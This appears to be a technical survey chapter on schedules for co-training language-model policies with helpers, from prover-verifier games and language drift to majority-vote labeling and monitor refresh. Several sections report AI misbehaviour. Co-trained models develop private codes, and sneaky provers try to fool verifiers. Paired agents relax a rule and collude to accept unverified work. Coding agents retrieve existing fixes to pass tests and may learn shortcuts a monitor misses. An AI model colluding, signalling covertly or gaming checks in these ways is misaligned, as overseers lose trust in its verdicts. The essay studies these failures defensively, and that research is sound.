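Cycling and collapse usually show up in the training statistics, but two co-trained models can also fail while both rewards rise smoothly, because they learn to raise each other's rewards instead of doing the task. This can happen when both models are rewarded for agreeing, one can pass information to the other, and nothing outside the pair checks what that information means.

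Co-trained models can develop a private code without either one intending to. Suppose a helper writes critiques of the policy's answers to yes-or-no questions, and both models earn a reward when the policy's revised answer is right. By chance, the helper starts its critiques with "However" slightly more often when the answer is wrong. A policy that switches its answer when it sees "However" then earns slightly more, so training makes that reaction more likely. This in turn increases the helper's reward for starting with "However" when the answer is wrong, so training strengthens that habit too. Eventually the policy relies on the first word alone, and the reasons after it no longer have to make sense.

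Outside labels alone don't prevent a private code. A code could develop even when the revised answer is graded against a reference answer, because the label depends on the outcome and not on the critique. Hint-givers and critique writers are the helpers most likely to develop one, since they send text to the policy and largely share its goal. A discriminator is less likely to because its goal opposes the policy's. HiLL's discount for dependence on the hint also penalizes answers that rely on a private code.

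### A two-message example

Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and a prover is given a label marking each one as correct or incorrect. For each solution, the prover can send a verifier one of two messages, "check line 3" or "check line 5". The verifier then accepts or rejects the solution, and both models receive a reward of 1 if the verdict is right.

Let $x$ be how much more often the prover sends "check line 3" for correct solutions than for wrong ones, and $y$ how much more often the verifier accepts after "check line 3" than after "check line 5". The verdict is right with probability

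$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + xy)$$

In the cycling game, one model raised the product $xy$ and the other lowered it. Here both raise it, so gradient steps of size $\eta$ give

$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

If both start at 0.02 and $\eta = 0.1$, each grows by 10% per step and reaches its maximum of 1 after about 41 steps, when every verdict is right. By then, "Check line 3" means that the solution is correct, whatever line 3 contains, so an outsider who follows the advice may learn nothing. If both start at −0.02, the two messages end up with the opposite meanings and the reward is just as high.

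The training statistics look perfect, but the verifier fails against a prover with a different goal. If the verifier is frozen and the prover is trained to get every solution accepted, the prover learns to send "check line 3" every time. The verifier then accepts everything, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Suppose the prover can also send a third message, a proof, but only when the solution is correct. If the prover and verifier share a reward, sending the proof earns no more than sending "check line 3", so they will probably settle on whichever message is used more early on. If the prover is instead rewarded whenever the verifier accepts, even when the solution is wrong, it will send "check line 3" for wrong solutions too. The verifier will then learn to stop accepting solutions on the basis of that message, which leaves the proof as the only message worth accepting.

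### Freezing the verifier to expose a code

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison with small neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In their Find-The-Plus task, each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one three-pixel-wide plus sign, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, but the prover sees all of it and sends 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into places to look.

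In adversarial training, the verifier was trained toward the right answer and the prover was always trained toward "blue". In collaborative training, both were trained toward the right answer. Anil and colleagues then froze each verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further with acceptance as its only goal and by adjusting the 32 numbers directly with a powerful optimizer.

| Attack on the frozen verifier | Adversarial training | Collaborative training |
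|---|---|---|
| Further-trained prover | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Directly optimized messages | 0.99 | 0.00 |

These scores fit the table caption's label, specificity, which is the share of images without a blue plus that the verifier rejects. The paper's text calls them precision, the share of accepted images that really have a blue plus. But precision cannot be zero here, because every verifier had a recall of 1.0, meaning that it accepted all the images with a blue plus. The collaboratively trained verifier accepted everything, so its precision would be 50% with equal numbers of both kinds of image. The adversarially trained verifier's precision was perfect or nearly so, whichever measure the scores report.

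After adversarial training, the prover's message had become evidence that the verifier checked for itself. The prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it pointed to the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

A verifier can be right because it checks the evidence or because it has learned what Anil and colleagues call the prover's "tell", a feature of the message that happens to correlate with the right answer, so accuracy during training would not have revealed the difference. Freezing the verifier and changing the prover's goal shows which explanation is correct. A developer could run the same test on a language-model verifier, though searching over text is harder than adjusting 32 numbers, and a failed search would not prove that no misleading message exists.

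Anil and colleagues' good result comes from the best of four training runs, at the checkpoint where the frozen verifier did best. They chose the checkpoint this way because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Their experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can produce honest checking, but not how reliably it does.

Opposed goals don't guarantee a useful protocol in theory either. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send good ones, and neither model can improve by changing its strategy alone. Anil and colleagues also proved that if the prover commits to its strategy first, anticipating the verifier's response, it does best by revealing nothing. The equilibria are all sound only when the verifier commits first, before it sees the particular problem. Later work has trained language models as provers and verifiers in rounds.

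### Fluent English with a private meaning

Codes between language models could be harder to notice, because the messages can remain ordinary sentences. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. Both models earned a reward when the listener chose correctly, and people later replaced the listener.

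A speaker and listener trained together from scratch picked out the right scene from a similar-looking pair 98% of the time. People who read the same messages did no better than chance (50%), which is unsurprising because nothing in the training involved English. But a speaker that first learned to write captions also became harder for people to understand. Before any reward training, people picked the right scene from its captions about 78% of the time. After it was fine-tuned with a co-trained listener, the listener succeeded 82% of the time and people only 62%. Its messages had degenerated into strings such as "it is camping camping".

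To find out whether a code could develop without broken English, Lazaridou and colleagues then let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. Every message was therefore fluent and true. They compared three versions of training, each of which updated more of the two models:

| Parts that the reward could change | Trained listener | Human listeners | Gap |
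|---|---|---|---|
| Caption chooser | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Also the listener's image network | 96% | 88% | +8 |

The gap changed by 12 points because the trained listener improved by eight and people dropped by four. The drop among people could be noise if each version had about 400 human judgments, as in the paper's main comparison. The trained listener's improvement is harder to attribute to noise, and people showed no similar improvement.

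In one test, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene it described, but the trained listener picked the right one. To the two models, the sentence may have meant that Mike had a yellow hat, or that the image was darker. An automated check for grammar or truth would have found nothing wrong. The problem did show up as a gap in performance between a familiar partner and a new one, which a developer can measure without knowing what the code means.

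### Freezing one of the two speakers

If the listener cannot change, it cannot learn a new meaning for "Mike has a hat". Lazaridou and colleagues repeated some of their training with a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed. The table gives the success rate of the listener used in training, followed by that of people:

| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Frozen listener |
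|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a KL penalty | 79% / 69% | 81% / 75% |
| Fine-tuned while still learning captions | 94% / 71% | 80% / 68% |
| Chooses among its own captions | 92% / 81% | 93% / 86% |
| Chooses by predicting the listener | 83% / 86% | 88% / 87% |

People did better with three of the four speakers when the listener was frozen. For the speaker that kept learning captions, the gap between the listener and people shrank from 23 points to 12, but only because the listener did worse. With both fine-tuned speakers, people also scored below the 78% they reached with the untrained captioner. A speaker can still learn to exploit the particular ways a frozen listener misreads some messages.

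Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had a similar outcome in an earlier study of negotiation, *Deal or No Deal?* They trained two models on 5,808 conversations in which people divided books, hats and balls between them. Each side valued the items differently and couldn't see the other's values. When they then updated both models by reinforcement learning, the models' language diverged from human language, though they give no figures for this. They therefore updated only one model and kept the other fixed. They also trained the learner on human conversations again after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

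The learner beat its frozen partner by 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. The untrained negotiator had done better against people, scoring 4.7 and reaching agreement 77% of the time, compared with 67% for the learner. The learner had practiced on a frozen partner that gave in more easily than people do, so its strategy did not transfer, though its English stayed usable. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) concludes from the work on language drift that a fixed listener largely prevents words from changing their meaning. The two experiments are compatible with that conclusion if it is limited to meaning.

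### Keeping both models in training

Freezing one side can cost a lot of performance. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this with two translators. The first turns French into English, the second turns that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German. Both scores below use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation:

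| Training on the joint task | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second translator only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for likely English | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both, with rewards for likely English and for matching a picture | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Joint training improved the German but ruined the English. The reward for likely English came from a language model, which checked style but not meaning, so "democracy is a political system" would score well even as a code for two elephants and a lion. To check meaning, Lee and colleagues added visual grounding. Every sentence described a photograph, and a separate model scored how well the English matched it. When the language model was trained on image captions, it accounted for most of the recovery, and the pictures added about one point. When it was trained on Wikipedia articles, the pictures added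 two.

The constrained translators also produced better German than the unconstrained ones. Both models have to learn a private code from scratch, whereas English already worked well as a code.

The method in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) needs neither pictures nor an English-language reward. It copies the current pair of models and trains the copies together for a short time. The copy of the first translator then writes a set of English translations, which the original learns to imitate for a limited number of steps. Finally, the original second translator adapts to the new English, and the cycle repeats. Regular patterns should be easier than oddities to learn from a few examples, so imitation should pass on the improvement but filter out much of the code. In most cycles, the imitator's English was more natural than that of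 the model it imitated.

In the same translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Freezing the first translator raised the German score by only 5.3 points. Seeded iterated learning raised it by 12.6 and preserved the English. When Lu and colleagues switched from seeded iterated learning to ordinary joint training partway through, the English immediately began to deteriorate, so the pressure toward a private code was still present. Phase length also matters, because copies that train together for too long have already drifted by the time they start teaching.

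The comparison with a frozen translator is of limited use to a developer. If the first translator is the policy, freezing it means not training the policy. Neither translation study reports what happens when the second translator is frozen and the first is trained.

### How much of this applies to current language models

These speakers, listeners and translators were all small networks, most of them recurrent, trained on narrow tasks between 2017 and 2020. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a modern language model and a co-trained helper develop a private code and whether freezing the helper would prevent it. Such a code could well develop, because the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. But a large model starts with a much stronger tendency to use ordinary language, and most training runs penalize departures from a reference model. Both should slow the code's development,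 though it's unknown by how much.

Newer work finds that language can drift even without a second learner. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study models that reason in writing and are rewarded only for a correct final answer, whether or not the reasoning is readable. They prove that such training places no limit on how far the reasoning can move from human language, whereas imitating a fixed dataset does. In their experiments, the drift appeared mainly on tasks where the starting model lacked the right kind of reasoning. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also drifted in different ways, so a model from one run might not be able to follow the reasoning of a model from another.

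They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reachable reward, but this result is weaker than it seems because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, and it grows without limit as a model becomes certain of the right answer. Even a model that wrote perfect English and was always right would count as having drifted very far.

The result matters for frozen helpers because a frozen scorer that reads only the final answer leaves the reasoning just as unconstrained. A frozen helper can't learn a new code with the policy, but freezing it doesn't make the policy's language readable. A verifier frozen after collaborative training also keeps whatever code it has learned, as the collaborative verifier of Anil and colleagues did.

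### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Models can also raise each other's reward without exchanging messages, if they are rewarded for agreeing. TTRL, which predates R-Zero, uses the policy as its own helper. Both methods reward the policy for matching its own majority vote, but TTRL does so on questions that people wrote.

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over 11 attempts is correct only about 25% of the time, so about three-quarters of votes reward the wrong answer. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, and the next vote is even more likely to choose it. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proves that in this two-answer model the success rate goes to zero if it starts below one half and to 100% if it starts above. With several different wrong answers, the right one can win with less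 than half the attempts, but a wrong answer that wins the vote still becomes more common. Throughout, the policy's attempts agree more often, so its reward rises.

Co-RL trains two separate models on the same unlabeled questions. Each model's majority answer serves as the label for the other, so neither votes on its own reward. If the two start with success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ on a question and learn equally fast, then both end up right when

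$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

and both end up wrong when the sum is below 1. A model with a 90% success rate can thus rescue one with 20%.

The same rule can also make the stronger model worse. With success rates of 60% and 30%, the stronger model would have become right by labeling for itself, but training with the weaker one leaves both wrong. If all combinations of starting rates were equally common, self-labeling and Co-RL would both finish with an average accuracy of 50%. Co-RL has an advantage only if the right model tends to be more confident than the wrong one. The two models also have to make different mistakes, because nothing can correct them on a question that both usually get wrong.

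In practice the method worked well. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen models with Llama models of similar size, trained them on problems from the MATH dataset, and gave one member of each pair rephrased questions. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science:

| Model | Before | TTRL | Co-RL | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
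| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |

At the end of training, the two larger models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 with Co-RL than with TTRL. Most of that gap comes from TTRL collapsing late in training, as its majority answers became less accurate. In the paper's main results, which presumably use earlier checkpoints, Co-RL leads by only 2.0 and 4.6 points on the same benchmark. A developer who stopped TTRL before the collapse would lose little accuracy, but it is hard to know when to stop without reference answers.

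Across 12 runs, the less the two models agreed, the more they gained over TTRL. By the end of training, the majority answers of two models from the same family matched on 80% of questions, compared with 68% for models from different families and 60% with rephrased questions. High agreement between a policy and a co-trained labeler is therefore a warning sign when nothing else checks the answers.

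Yang and colleagues also compared a learning labeler with a fixed one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.8% when a fixed 3-billion-parameter one supplied its labels, and 57.4% when the two learned together and labeled for each other. A fixed teacher can't pick up the policy's mistakes, but it keeps making its own, whereas the smaller model improved from 42.1% to 47.8% when it learned too.

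### Approval that develops without weight updates

Models with frozen weights can still change their behavior if they remember earlier interactions. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a language model each do a task and then review the other's work, ten times in a row. The rules allow them to accept work only after reading its complete log, but the logs are too long to send, so they should always reject. After each review, they learn whether their verdict matched the quality of the work. Because the work is correct 87% of the time, most rejections are marked wrong.

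No pair accepted each other's work in the first episode. The models then wrote notes to themselves that relaxed the rule, and over ten episodes both accepted without the log 65% of the time. None of this was secret, and most of the work they approved was fine, but their approval no longer depended on evidence. Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that penalized every acceptance without a log, even when the work was correct. Mutual acceptance fell to 1% of episodes, with no detectable change in how well the model did its own tasks.

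*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how long the habit lasts in three other models. After being told that rewards had stopped, pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit in every case. A developer who wants a frozen helper to behave the same way throughout a run therefore also has to reset its memory or hold it constant.

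## Schedules between freezing and continuous co-training

Developers can choose $N$, the number of policy updates between helper updates. Continuous co-training has $N = 1$, and a frozen helper has an $N$ larger than the number of policy updates in the run. Any value in between is possible. Developers can also make each helper update smaller, for example by averaging the helper's new weights with its old ones.

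A long interval gives the policy a stable objective and the developer time to test the next helper before using it. But the policy also has longer to find the current helper's errors, or to outgrow its tasks and hints. With frozen scorers, trouble appeared after about 20 steps in *SWE-World*, 120 in *Cooper* and 300 in the experiment by Chi and colleagues.

Suppose a refresh costs as much as $c$ policy updates, and that $t$ updates after a refresh the policy wastes a fraction $at$ of each update because the helper is out of date. The average loss per policy update is then

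$$\frac{aN}{2} + \frac{c}{N}$$

which is smallest at $N = \sqrt{2c/a}$. If a refresh costs 20 updates and the policy wastes a tenth of each update after 100 steps, the best interval is 200 updates, with a loss of 20%. Refreshing every 50 updates or every 800 would lose 42.5%. Because of the square root, a helper that goes out of date four times as fast needs refreshing only twice as often.

This model assumes that the loss grows steadily, but exploitation often starts abruptly, as it did in *Cooper*. When it does, the interval between refreshes has to be shorter than the time the policy takes to find its first exploit, whatever resources a refresh requires.

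### A slowly averaged teacher

In TTRL, the policy labels questions by a majority vote among its own current answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, gave the vote to a slower copy of the policy in a method called Co-rewarding-II. This teacher answers each math question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The policy also answers eight times and earns a point for each answer that matches. At every step, the teacher's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the policy's weights $\theta$:

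$$\phi_k = \alpha_k\,\phi_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k$$

The averaging weight $\alpha_k$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run, so the teacher changes fastest at the start. At the end of a 320-step run, the teacher's weights are an average of about 20% the initial model, 54% policies from the first half of the run and 26% from the second half. The teacher changes at every step, but by then it is well over 100 steps behind the policy.

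The paper's results allow a comparison with both extremes. The scores below are averages over four math benchmarks, in percent, for two models and two sets of training questions:

| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B, MATH | Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 58.6 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Frozen teacher | 58.5 | 58.5 | 39.3 | 36.9 |
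| Slowly averaged teacher | 60.3 | 61.3 | 40.6 | 39.0 |
| Reference answers | 60.3 | 65.0 | 39.7 | 40.7 |

The slowly averaged teacher beat the frozen one by 1.3 to 2.8 points and the current policy's votes by 1.7 to 4.0. Using the current policy is riskier than the table suggests, because at least some of its scores come from checkpoints saved before training collapsed. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 73.4% before the collapse to 2.8% after it. In one published example, the policy reached the correct answer, 142, in its reasoning and then gave 0 to match its other attempts.

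Both extremes did worse in that 4-billion-parameter setting because their labels did not keep improving. The frozen teacher's labels stayed about 25% accurate throughout. The current policy's labels improved briefly and then fell to almost zero accuracy, while the averaged teacher's improved steadily. Training on mostly wrong labels can still be somewhat useful, partly because a wrong label has no effect in GRPO when none of the policy's answers matches it.

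The frozen arm may have had another handicap. The teacher is also the reference model in GRPO's penalty for drift, so freezing it ties the policy more closely to its initial weights. The penalty was small, though, so this probably explains little of the gap. More seriously, the method has no outside labels. Averaging delays the spread of a wrong answer from policy to teacher, but if the policy keeps giving that answer, the teacher will eventually give it too. The runs lasted at most 330 steps, which may be too short to show this.

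### Replacing the teacher after each epoch

*LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen teacher with one replaced after each pass through the training data. The tasks were open-ended requests from WildChat users. A language model called the coach reads the policy's answer and a checklist of quality criteria, then writes general advice, such as "support abstract claims with concrete details". Only the teacher sees this advice. The policy learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities throughout the policy's own answers.

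The policy in this comparison was Qwen3-8B. The coach was always the untrained version of that model, and so was the frozen teacher. The replaced teacher took the policy's weights at the end of each epoch. Training lasted three epochs of about 29 updates each, so the replaced teacher changed only twice during training.

| Training | WildChat score | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 83.5 |
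| Reinforcement learning on a judge's score | 79.2 | 81.3 |
| Frozen teacher | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Teacher replaced each epoch | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| Teacher replaced each epoch, plus general prompts | 80.7 | 79.9 |

Replacing the teacher raised scores by 0.7 points on the kind of task used in training but lowered them by 8.2 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The gain rests on GPT-4o's grades for 250 prompts and has no error bars, so it could be noise, but the drop is much harder to dismiss as noise. A frozen teacher keeps pulling the policy towards the initial model's behavior, whereas a replacement teacher has already lost whatever the policy lost in the previous epoch.

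Ye and colleagues recovered 5.0 of the 8.2 lost points, without lowering the WildChat score, by adding one general prompt for every four WildChat prompts. The teacher for the general prompts was the initial model, which received no advice. The best version with replacement therefore used a refreshed teacher for the new skill and a frozen one for the old skills.

Yin and colleagues found a far larger benefit from a changing teacher, but they tested on mathematics competitions, which would not reveal this kind of forgetting. A developer who refreshes a teacher also needs to test abilities outside the training task.

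### Giving a learning helper more weight over time

A schedule can also control how much the helper's signal counts while the helper is still learning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, trained agents to assess their own progress before each action. The agent labels its latest step positive, neutral or negative, gives a short reason, and reads this assessment before it acts. The labels also become small rewards $r_t$ of +0.1, 0 or −0.1, which the method adds to the task's reward:

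$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

The weight $\lambda$ is zero for the first 40 of 100 training steps, so at first the assessments only guide the agent's actions. It rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns to zero by step 80. The table gives success rates in WebShop, a simulated online store, for a 1.7-billion-parameter agent:

| Use of self-assessments | Success |
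|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Full reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Guidance only, no reward | 49.2% |
| Staged reward, not reduced at the end | 53.2% |
| Full schedule | 56.3% |

Rewarding the assessments from the start was worse than not rewarding them at all. An episode in WebShop can last 15 steps, so an agent that praises every step could earn 1.5 points at full weight, more than the 1 point it typically gets for completing the task. The incentive to do this is strongest early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds. Returning $\lambda$ to zero leaves about 20 training steps in which only the task is rewarded.

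The assessor shares the policy's weights and stays in use after training, so these results are only indirect evidence about a removable helper. In an experiment more directly relevant to freezing, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model offline to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model's assessments, then used it in reinforcement learning. When its assessments served as rewards, training was unstable, and when they only guided actions, the gains didn't last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the fixed training examples and the situations that the changing policy reached.

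That experiment changed both the source and the timing of the assessments, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of learning online. DARC's task-setter also learned before the policy's run, yet it worked well, perhaps because a question's difficulty depends less on the policy than a step's value does. A step that is promising for a skilled agent may leave a weaker one stuck.

### Training in rounds against a fixed verifier

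The order of updates also matters, and Anil and colleagues' theory supports having the verifier commit to its strategy first. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) based a training schedule for language models at OpenAI on this order. The prover wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and a much smaller verifier scored them.

Each round first trains the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A program labels the solutions by comparing their final answers with the known ones. The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, the prover is rewarded most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it is rewarded most for incorrect solutions that do. The next verifier trains on solutions from the initial prover and all earlier rounds, so it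 learns from the incorrect solutions that convinced earlier verifiers.

Both models restart from their initial weights in every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. A prover that loses ability in one round therefore can't carry the damage into the next through its weights, whereas the policy did in JoMoHa's long alternating phases. The length of a round also depends on the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues stopped training the prover once the verifier scored its wrong solutions as high as its correct ones.

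The schedule worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict the mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either problem.

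The final helpful prover was more accurate than the initial model, and people with 45 seconds per solution could check its work about as well as the initial model's. But it was less accurate than a prover trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

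Splitting the prover in two removed this gap. A solver is trained only to give correct answers and is then frozen. A translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form that the verifier can check. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes an argument for a wrong one. The verifier again moves first, and the translators respond to it.

For a problem $x$ and the solver's solution $s$, let $\tau(s)$ be the translation and $v$ the verifier's score between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee prove that the game is at equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

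- Faithfulness: $\tau(s)$ gives the same final answer as $s$.
- Completeness: if that answer is correct, $v(x, \tau(s)) = 1$.
- Soundness: any solution $z$ with a wrong answer gets $v(x, z) = 0$.

A perfect classifier would make no errors, so the best strategy for a verifier that moves first has zero loss. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky translator would switch to that solution and the verifier's loss would rise above zero. A faithful translator that changed the solver's answer could always get a higher reward by keeping it, because any translation that fits the translator's role gets a higher reward than any that doesn't.

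The theorem covers only final answers, so a correct answer with invalid reasoning satisfies all three conditions. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would also satisfy them without reading the reasoning. Using a small verifier makes this less likely, but the theorem doesn't require one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the solver's answers are correct or that training two neural networks in rounds will reach an equilibrium.

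Kim and Lee tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On 1,024 math problems, the solver scored 57.0%, the translator 56.9% and a prover from the ordinary game 22.3%. The translator preserved accuracy by keeping the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but this doesn't show that its solutions were easier to check. The solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but no human readers tested them. Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary prover may have scored so low partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

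### Retraining a scorer between phases

A scorer for open-ended tasks needs new labels at each refresh, and there is no answer key to supply them. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, obtain them from the way their system produced each answer. J-Zero has a task-setter, a policy and a scorer called the Judge, which starts as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. In each iteration, the task-setter and the policy train in turn while the Judge stays fixed. The Judge then learns from two kinds of answer pairs:

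| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's | The task-setter's | Only the policy trains to answer well |
| One combined from the policy's answers to smaller subtasks | The policy's direct answer | Smaller subtasks are easier to answer |

These labels don't depend on the Judge's own scores, so it can't simply confirm its existing preferences, but they are still assumptions. At the start, the task-setter and the policy have barely diverged, so the order in the first kind of pair may be close to arbitrary. Combined answers are also probably longer than direct ones, which could teach the Judge to favor length.

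J-Zero kept improving for at least ten iterations, while R-Zero and a related system, G-Zero, got worse after two. J-Zero beat the baselines by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 on tasks without them. R-Zero relies on majority votes instead of a trained reward model, so this lead doesn't measure the value of updating the Judge. Chu and colleagues also ran the fairer test, comparing the updated Judge with a frozen one, and the updated Judge did better overall.

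*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) makes the broadest case for refreshing scorers. It argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding their verification systems. Its main evidence comes from coding agents rewarded when their patches pass a project's tests.

The team had already cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it and removed later commits from the projects' histories, because these could reveal the fix. Agents still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Of these attempts, 72% passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts.

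The team therefore added a monitor that checks the agent's commands, file edits and network use against a list of suspicious patterns, and lowers the reward for a match. After each training interval, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent attempts, including some that passed the tests, and looks for new shortcuts. The team adds recurring ones to the list before the next interval. This refreshes the helper through its rules, without changing any weights. The rates below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

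| Outcome | No monitor | Updated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The unmonitored agent passed the tests 7.7 points more often, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen it. But the monitor both trained the monitored agent and determined which passes counted as clean, so flagged shortcuts could have dropped partly because that agent learned shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognize. Human review of a sample of clean passes would help settle this.

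The experiment also had no arm with a monitor frozen at its first version, so it shows that monitoring helped but not how much the updates added. Other policies have exploited frozen scorers, which makes the claim that verification must keep pace with the policy plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it.

### Testing a new helper before using it

A gap between updates lets a developer reject a bad helper before the policy trains on it. Kirchner and colleagues tested each finished verifier by training new sneaky provers against it and counting the updates they needed to fool it. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 updates against verifiers that had 1/100 of the prover's compute. Verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until late in the five rounds.

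They also gave each verifier sets of solutions, half of them correct, and checked whether the solution it scored highest was correct. Larger sets contain more wrong solutions, so a scoring error is more likely to put one of them first. Both tests look for a scorer's mistakes, which makes them more informative than accuracy on a fixed benchmark, which was a poor guide in *Cooper*.

A later version of a helper can be worse than an earlier one. The Qwen Team tested five successive sets of instructions for an agent that evaluates whole software projects. Each task had up to four candidate projects, and the original projects' unit tests served as an approximate standard for which was best. The share of tasks on which the evaluator picked the best candidate rose from 57.9% with the first version to 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth version added more detailed rules and scored 59.6%, so the team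 kept the fourth.

The third version was best by another measure, the average loss in test score from a wrong choice. A test should therefore match the helper's job. A scorer that filters training data mainly has to find the best candidates, while one that supplies rewards for GRPO also has to rank ordinary answers correctly.

A developer can separate a helper's improvement from the policy's by testing the updated helper with a fixed policy. Wang and colleagues tested their self-assessing agents this way, pairing one fixed policy with assessors from successive checkpoints, and later assessors helped it more. Such tests are practical between rounds or epochs. When updates happen at every step, a developer has time only for quick checks, such as a small set of known exploits, and needs saved checkpoints in case a problem appears later.

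### Memory, compute and labels

The main costs differ by schedule:

| Schedule | Memory for the helper | Extra compute | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Weights | Running the helper | None |
| Slowly averaged copy | None if GRPO already keeps a reference model | Eight more answers per question in Co-rewarding-II | None |
| Copy replaced each epoch | Weights | Running the helper | None |
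| Rounds from initial weights | Training state, but only between policy phases | A full policy run per round | For solutions from each new prover |
| Updated every step | Weights and training state | A helper update per step | Throughout the run |

Training a model takes much more memory than running it, about 16 bytes per parameter instead of 2 in a common setup. An 8-billion-parameter helper needs roughly 16 GB when frozen and 128 GB when it is being trained, not counting the memory used to process text. Training in phases lets a developer move the helper's training state off the GPUs while the policy learns. Updating only a small set of added weights also reduces the memory needed.

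Generating text often takes more compute than updating a helper. Ye and colleagues found that sampling the policy's answers and running the feedback model took up most of their training time, while the teacher's calculations added little. Co-rewarding-II doubles the number of sampled answers per question from eight to sixteen. J-Zero avoids human labels, but its models must divide a task, answer every part and combine the results to produce each combined answer.

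If people supply the labels, a shorter interval leaves fewer new labels for each update. With 10,000 comparisons and a run of 2,000 steps, a refresh every 200 steps can use 1,000 new comparisons, while an update at every step gets only five. That is too few to reveal most errors, and a noisy update can make the scorer worse. Reusing some old comparisons, as *DeepSeekMath* did, reduces the noise. Programs that check answers don't have this limit, so frequent updates are much more practical for mathematics and code than for tasks that need human judgment.
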